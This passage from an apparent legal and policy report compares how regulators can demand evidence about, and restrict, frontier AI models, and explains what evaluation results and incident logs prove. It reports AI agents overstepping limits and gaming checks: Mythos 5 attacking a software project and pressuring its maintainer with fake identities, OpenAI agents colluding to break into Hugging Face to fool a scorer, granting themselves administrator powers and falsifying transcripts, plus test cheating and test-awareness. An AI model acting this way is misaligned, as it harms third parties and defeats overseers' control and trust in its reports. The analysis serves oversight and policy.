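- carried out a cyberattack, or a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these causes alongside the casualty figures as if any one of them were enough, but the statute requires both the harm and one of the listed causes. The statute also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, which builds Casado's idea of marginal risk into the law. Developers make the first assessment, and the statute does not give a number for "material", so one developer could treat a 0.2% chance of catastrophe as material while another dismissed it.

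Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to CalMatters. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from published documents, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

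All developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to public accounts, OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the law might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

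SB 53 does not let California demand raw transcripts, test a model or stop its release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, such as when a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. He can also use an older state law to subpoena records when investigating a possible violation. Those records might show that a model is dangerous, but if the developer has described the danger honestly and followed its framework, SB 53 gives the state no further remedy. Newsom's September 2026 laws on audits may let outsiders check more.

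An employee may therefore be the state's best source. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to be right, but a general fear of AI is not enough. They can also report violations of the law itself.

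If the company dismisses such an employee, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The statute sets no standard of proof for stopping a dangerous model, although it sets two for these employment disputes.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. That would have given a judge a legal test for catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not provide. But the bill was also narrower than SB 53. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, it required the harm to be a "probable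 consequence" of the developer's activities, whereas SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, who enacted them in 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's thresholds for casualties and damage, and drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and can write further rules. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

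The amended act has no whistleblower test of its own, but New York's general employment law protects workers who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The wording is close to California's, but New York's law covers employees in any job. An engineer who builds training environments could rely on it without showing that risk assessment was part of her work.

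### One model in California and Brussels

Suppose a large developer called Larkfield sells a model named Heron in California and the EU. In Larkfield's tests, Heron could explain most of the steps in making a dangerous virus when its safeguards were off. With them on, it refused 99% of dangerous requests, and Larkfield concluded that the risk was low. One of the company's safety researchers thinks the test was too easy, because no tester spent more than a few minutes trying to get around a refusal.

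In California, Larkfield publishes a summary with the 99% figure, but outsiders cannot tell how hard the testers tried. The researcher reports her concern to the attorney general, who subpoenas the test records. If the records show that Larkfield knew the figure was misleading, he can seek a penalty. If Larkfield made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it, there is no violation, even if the safeguards are weak. To keep Heron off the market, the attorney general would have to rely on another law, such as public nuisance, and would face the same difficulties as the plaintiffs in the previous section.

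In Brussels, the AI Office asks Larkfield for the full results and sees how short the tests were. It decides the results are insufficient and appoints its own testers, who spend a week on the task and get usable instructions in 12 of 40 attempts. The Commission now has substantiated evidence that the safeguards fail against a determined user. It still has to explain why the instructions would help someone carry out an attack, since a novice would also need materials and laboratory skills. If it can, it can require stronger safeguards, and could consider withdrawing Heron if Larkfield refused.

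Even if the California official is as worried as the Commission, he can act only on what Larkfield said or did. The Commission can also act on what the model does in tests.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The United States has no federal law like SB 53 for frontier models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.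 These steps do not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

The FTC can demand documents under a low standard: it needs only "reason to believe" that a company may hold information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and courts usually do so if the request is relevant and not too burdensome. The agency could therefore get many of the records that the nonprofits and state attorneys general are still trying to obtain.

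The FTC would find it much harder to restrict a model. A practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. If "likely" means more likely than not, a 1% chance of catastrophe does not qualify. However, under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, an injury can be substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". The agency could therefore argue that exposing people to the risk is itself the injury. Courts have accepted that argument in some ordinary consumer cases, but nobody has tried it for an unprecedented catastrophe.

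A deception case would be more conventional. The FTC could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its own test results. Even then, the natural remedy would be to correct the claims, as with Florida's complaint about ChatGPT.

The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction while its case proceeds, if it believes a company is violating the law or about to do so. Under the statute, the judge must consider the FTC's chance of success, the balance of interests and the public interest. The statute does not mention irreparable harm, which gives the FTC an advantage over the private plaintiffs in *Winter*. But the FTC would still have to show that it was likely to prove unfairness or deception.

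### The order against Claude Fable 5

The fastest restriction on a frontier model in 2026 came through export controls. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

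The Commerce Department based the letter partly on a rule that lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will divert a product to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule does not define that risk as a probability. The department did not have to persuade a judge first or invite public comment, because this kind of letter takes effect immediately, according to Lawfare. Reuters saw a copy in which Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

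The public evidence was thin. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique, which came from researchers at Amazon, was to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. In one instance, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

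Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat most of the test because many of the models were commercially available.

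The result does not fully address Lutnick's stated concern, which was about foreign intelligence services and also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mayer Brown thought such capabilities gave the department some factual basis, but called a worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. It also questioned whether export law covers remote access to a model, because the department had previously taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export.

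Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked Lutnick what "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

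The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The filter may have reduced a risk that was already small, but it would not stop a foreign government from stealing the model.

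A brief suspension, like a police stop, can be reasonable on weak evidence, but Lutnick's order had no end date or published conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had to satisfy the department without knowing what standard the department was applying. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority, but the case may have become moot when the controls ended.

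### The powers compared

The table shows these laws as they stood in early December 2026. Under most of them, a regulator can obtain information on much weaker grounds than it needs to restrict a model. Export control is the exception, because a finding that justifies demanding information is also enough to restrict the model immediately.

| Legal power | Trigger | Access gained | Standard before the regulator may restrict a model |
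|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 90 | Scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | None directly, but an alert can lead to an investigation | No power to restrict |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Commission needs information to check compliance | Documents and written answers | No power to restrict |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Company's information is insufficient, or Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The model and its source code | No power to restrict |
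| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission considers a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Dialogue with the company | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards; no separate test for withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | New model, internal risk assessment or critical safety incident | Published reports and confidential summaries | No power to restrict; penalties for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New model or safety incident | Published frameworks and incident reports | No power to restrict; penalties for violations |
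| FTC Act | "Reason to believe" a company may have relevant information | Documents, written answers and testimony | Proof of an unfair or deceptive practice; likely success for an early court order |
| US export controls | Commerce Department finds an "unacceptable risk" of diversion | None directly, though Anthropic agreed to share more | The same "unacceptable risk" |

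## What do evaluation results prove?

A regulator or court that obtains a developer's test results still has to work out what they show about future harm. A score only records what a model did in a test. Anyone who argues from a score that the model could lead to a catastrophe has to show that the score reflects a real capability, that a person or the model itself could use it outside the test, that safeguards would fail, and that very large harm would follow. Most tests provide evidence for only one or two of these claims.

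### From a score to a harm

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. A model had to take control of the research division's computers, and AISI had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

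The score is strong evidence of capability here. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on the same test.

The models' success on AISI's simulated network is weaker evidence that they could break into real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, that AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, the median run cost only $168, which would deter few attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended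 organisation, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The test provides no evidence about safeguards, because AISI had disabled them. It also does not show that a successful attack would cause a catastrophe such as mass deaths. The target was a fictional company's computers, so a plaintiff would need other evidence about what an attacker could do to a hospital or a power grid.

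Other kinds of test support other steps.

| Type of test | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model has relevant knowledge | Whether it can carry out a long task |
| Simulated task, such as Zero Energy | The model has a capability | Real defenders and safeguards |
| Trial with human volunteers | People can use the capability | More skilled users and newer models |
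| Attempts to defeat safeguards | The safeguards resist known methods | Methods the testers did not try |
| Simulated chance to break the rules | The model might misuse its own capability | How often such chances arise in ordinary use |

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

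Newer work supports their argument. In 2026 AISI reported that letting agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI said after Zero Energy that the models' true capabilities probably exceeded what it had described.

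Successes can also mislead, if the model saw the answers in training or cheated. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. A judge shown a high score should ask whether anyone has checked the transcripts.

If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, that is still some evidence that the model lacks it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the testers compare with likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers often have an advantage because they can use a version without safeguards or train it further on the dangerous task. This may let them outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government. The advantage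 mostly disappears if the model's weights are public.

When a test fails to draw out a dangerous ability, the result is better evidence about misuse by amateurs than about loss of control, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

Many of the lawsuits concern models that do not exist yet, and tests of current models are a poor guide to future ones. Developers look for early-warning abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear together. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. A court that had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had little reason to expect its successor to succeed every time.

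### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never attempts an attack. If the true probability of an attack in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 3/*n* rule introduced earlier comes from finding the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes n independent test runs without an attack, the 95% upper bound on its attack rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were that high, a million uses would produce about 10,000 attacks. The true rate could also be zero, and 300 clean runs are too few to distinguish between the two. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

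The rule assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each three times, and the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, they would have only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3%. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI added a caution on this point to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

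### How much a clean test should reassure a judge

The 3/*n* rule leaves out everything the judge knew before the test. To include that knowledge, she needs three numbers: how likely she thought the model was to be dangerous, how often the test detects a dangerous model, and how often it wrongly flags a safe one.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that detects 80% of dangerous models will catch 80 and miss 20. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it will also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 safe models and pass the other 855. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from a prior of 10% to 2.3%.

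If the test detects only 30% of the 100 dangerous models, it misses 70. Then 70 of the 925 models that pass are dangerous, so the probability that a passing model is dangerous falls only to 7.6%.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence separately from the prior. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. A dangerous model passes the better test 20% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 for the claim that the model is dangerous. A pass on the weaker test has a ratio of 0.74. A result with a ratio of 1 would not be evidence either way.

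The difference could change a judge's decision. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a safe one has none. The risk is then about 0.11% after a clean result on the better test and about 0.38% after a clean result on the weaker one. In the earlier example, a $10 billion halt was justified if the risk was above 0.2%, so here it would be justified only after the weaker test.

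A developer who offers a clean test result as evidence should have to say how often the test catches a model known to be dangerous. Researchers can estimate this rate by building models with a hidden ability and asking testers to find it. AISI has used such an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. But a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so the measured rate could be too high. Using this rate to judge risk also assumes that the judge sees all the results, but a developer could run several tests and show only the clean ones.

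### Ten runs out of 122

The best-documented case of misbehaviour during an outside test comes from AISI. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, AISI gave agents based on seven models a hacking challenge. It gave them live internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

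Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But that figure does not describe any particular model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound about 7%) |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher, although no model would have behaved differently. The interval is also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages online, and later agents found and used them.

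The incident is strong evidence that an AI agent can try to deceive and attack real people when nobody has told it to. No one can dismiss it as behaviour in a simulation. The companies can still argue that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI points out that the agents were not explicitly told how they were allowed to use the internet. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt is not a full explanation, because AISI found similar conduct in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

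A judge could reasonably use this evidence to require tighter limits on internet access during hacking tests, but not to conclude that one in twelve ordinary uses of these models leads to an attack.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test to measure this behaviour without endangering anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, which an AI model wrote and which were each run five times. In each scenario, GPT-6 Astra had a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated how the network and the people on it responded. The test measured whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software that its target relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

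With its hacking filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried its attack through to the end 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios, so its result is less certain.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is more informative than either percentage, because AISI designed the scenarios to elicit unsanctioned actions. Easier or clearer scenarios would have produced lower rates for both. In the ten scenarios where Astra had taken such actions most often, they occurred in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but a company could not rely on them alone.

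OpenAI appears to have reached the opposite conclusion in its system card, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because they cover different situations. Astra may behave better in everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem.

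For a catastrophic risk, rare situations may matter more than the average. Suppose one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's scenarios. Ten million tasks would then include 100 of them, and at AISI's rate Astra would attempt about 29 attacks, before subtracting any that the safeguards blocked. To use the 29.2% figure, a plaintiff would need evidence of how often such situations occur, which AISI's test did not measure. A developer relying on the flags from ordinary coding would have to show that its tasks included enough difficult cases.

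### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, because nobody real would be hurt. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks. A bad result can therefore overstate the danger. A model that concludes someone is checking its conduct may instead behave better than usual, so a clean result can be very weak evidence that it is safe.

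AISI found signs of the second effect when it investigated its July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack on the software project and let several models continue from there in a simulation. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. But its reasoning referred more often to the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. The researchers concluded that this awareness might partly explain its improvement over earlier Anthropic models.

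Suppose the test in the earlier calculation would catch 80% of dangerous models if none of them recognised it as a test. If five in eight of the models it would have caught recognise it and behave well, it catches only 30% of dangerous models. The probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result then rises from 2.3% to 7.6%. Repeating the test would not help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

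A developer might discount a bad result by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it knew nothing was real. The July incident weakens that argument. Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated, often for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could do the same harm outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model recognised the simulation.

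They also found that a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. They added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who shows a court that its model answers safety questions correctly has therefore shown rather little about what the model will do.

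### Three time horizons for one model

In METR's June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it was difficult to decide what counted as a success. The model's time horizon, the length of software task it could complete half the time, was about 11 hours when METR scored cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it scored cheating as success.

More runs might reduce the wide uncertainty in these estimates, but they would not settle how to score cheating, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control has reason to count at least some of it as success, since finding a hidden answer that the testers meant to protect is a relevant skill. The cheating is also evidence of how the model pursues a goal.

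The lowest estimate suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day, though METR did not consider even that estimate robust. None of the three estimates supports a firm upper limit. A rule that applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover this model under two of the three scoring methods. Even a horizon of 270 hours would be weak evidence that the model could run a biological laboratory or evade a security team, because it would concern software tasks.

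### A trial with human beginners

An important question about biological weapons is how much a model helps someone who lacks laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

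In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Using a statistical model to combine the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the beginners' chances or more than doubled them.

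The trial is better evidence about human users than any written test score, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar apart from their access to the models. It also tests marginal risk directly, because the comparison group could search the internet. A developer could fairly cite it against a claim that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into competent virologists, but not as proof that the chatbots gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the models could have roughly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

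The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can already do the manual work and recognise bad advice. By December 2026, the models it tested were more than a year old. To use the trial in a case about a current model, a developer would have to show that newer models help beginners no more than the old ones, which would probably take another trial.

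## What do training records and incident logs add?

Test results show what a model did, but often not why it did it or whether a later model would do the same. A developer's internal records can help answer both questions. Outsiders rarely see these records, but they learned an unusual amount after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits now rely on that incident.

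### Two accounts of the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

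These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

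| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than five weeks after the first alert in July | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Material | Training and test runs, security logs, stored files, its own staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, conversations with nine researchers |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards |
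| Subjects | Security, training, safeguards, the company's response and its plans | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Control over the text | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their agreement with the company also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked and whether the planned remedies were adequate. Anyone assessing the risk has little besides OpenAI's own account of those subjects, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

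### Computing power, data and rewards

Records of computing power show how large a training run was, and some laws use that as a trigger, but they are a poor guide to how a model will behave. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet nearly all the attackers came from the research model. This comparison is incomplete because OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each model it launched, and the research model may have had more chances to attack. The computing power allowed for each task is more informative. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

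Data records can show whether a model saw a test's answers during training, and what the developer tried to remove from the data. After the incident, OpenAI promised stronger filtering of AI-generated training data that could teach models to misbehave. Filtering is evidence of effort, but it does not show that a capability is absent. The developer still has to test the filtered model, because a filter can miss material, a model can work out a missing step from what remains, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

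The most explanatory evidence came from the reinforcement learning records. Each training environment consists of a practice task, some tools and a scoring rule. In one, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, the agent's tools could not do what the task required, so it gave itself administrator powers to finish it. Rewarding such conduct makes similar conduct more likely later. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating became more common during the training that produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases rose sharply.

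This evidence is directly relevant to future models, because a developer that reuses the same environments and scoring rules can expect similar behaviour. It does not prove that the rewards caused the increase, because the model was also becoming more capable and might have found more ways to cheat anyway. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty environments.

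Faulty tasks also mattered in the July test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as any other. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. That is higher than 22%, possibly because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so models may have cheated on some of the tasks counted as solved. A judge considering the next training run could ask how many of its tasks are impossible and whether anyone has checked the successes.

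### Checkpoints and safeguards

An investigator with a saved checkpoint can repeat an event with one thing changed, such as a clearer instruction, and see whether the behaviour disappears. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. That was a sensible precaution, and a court could still order a supervised test if OpenAI keeps the files.

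Checkpoint records also show which later models descend from a dangerous one. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. But on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, although OpenAI says its later training was different. The problem therefore involved more than one checkpoint, and a judge would need the full family tree to tell which products it might affect.

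To interpret an incident, investigators need a record of which safeguards were on. During the July test, OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking and did not use the instructions it gives its products. It later found that adding the product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If 5% of unprotected runs involved such an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.05%, or 500 attacks in a million runs. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess them. The experiments also concern OpenAI's products, not capability tests like the one in July, which deliberately run without these safeguards.

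### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI first gave the outside researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and at first the researchers could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

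It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time the researchers found a likely author for 99 of 100 random messages. With one miss in 100, up to nearly 5% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. But this was a great improvement, and the researchers learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

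A court could order the same check on any selection of transcripts a developer discloses, as long as a second record exists to sample from.

### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported the early explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

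Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, so they had little need to steal any. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, so the disagreement with OpenAI is partly about emphasis.

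The agents' goal still matters for prevention. If the goal is only to get answers, a developer can reduce the danger by keeping answers out of reach. If the goal is to fool a scorer, the same incentive exists in any task that a machine scores.

The transcripts also show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

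### Can a model's written reasoning reveal its motives?

Most of these findings depend on the agents' chains of thought. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described using chains of thought to catch models cheating, and found that the models knew their users would not want it. The July agents also wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, which gives the models less reason to disguise what they write. The agents' actions also matched their words, as they spent a great deal of effort trying to get past the check they wrote about.

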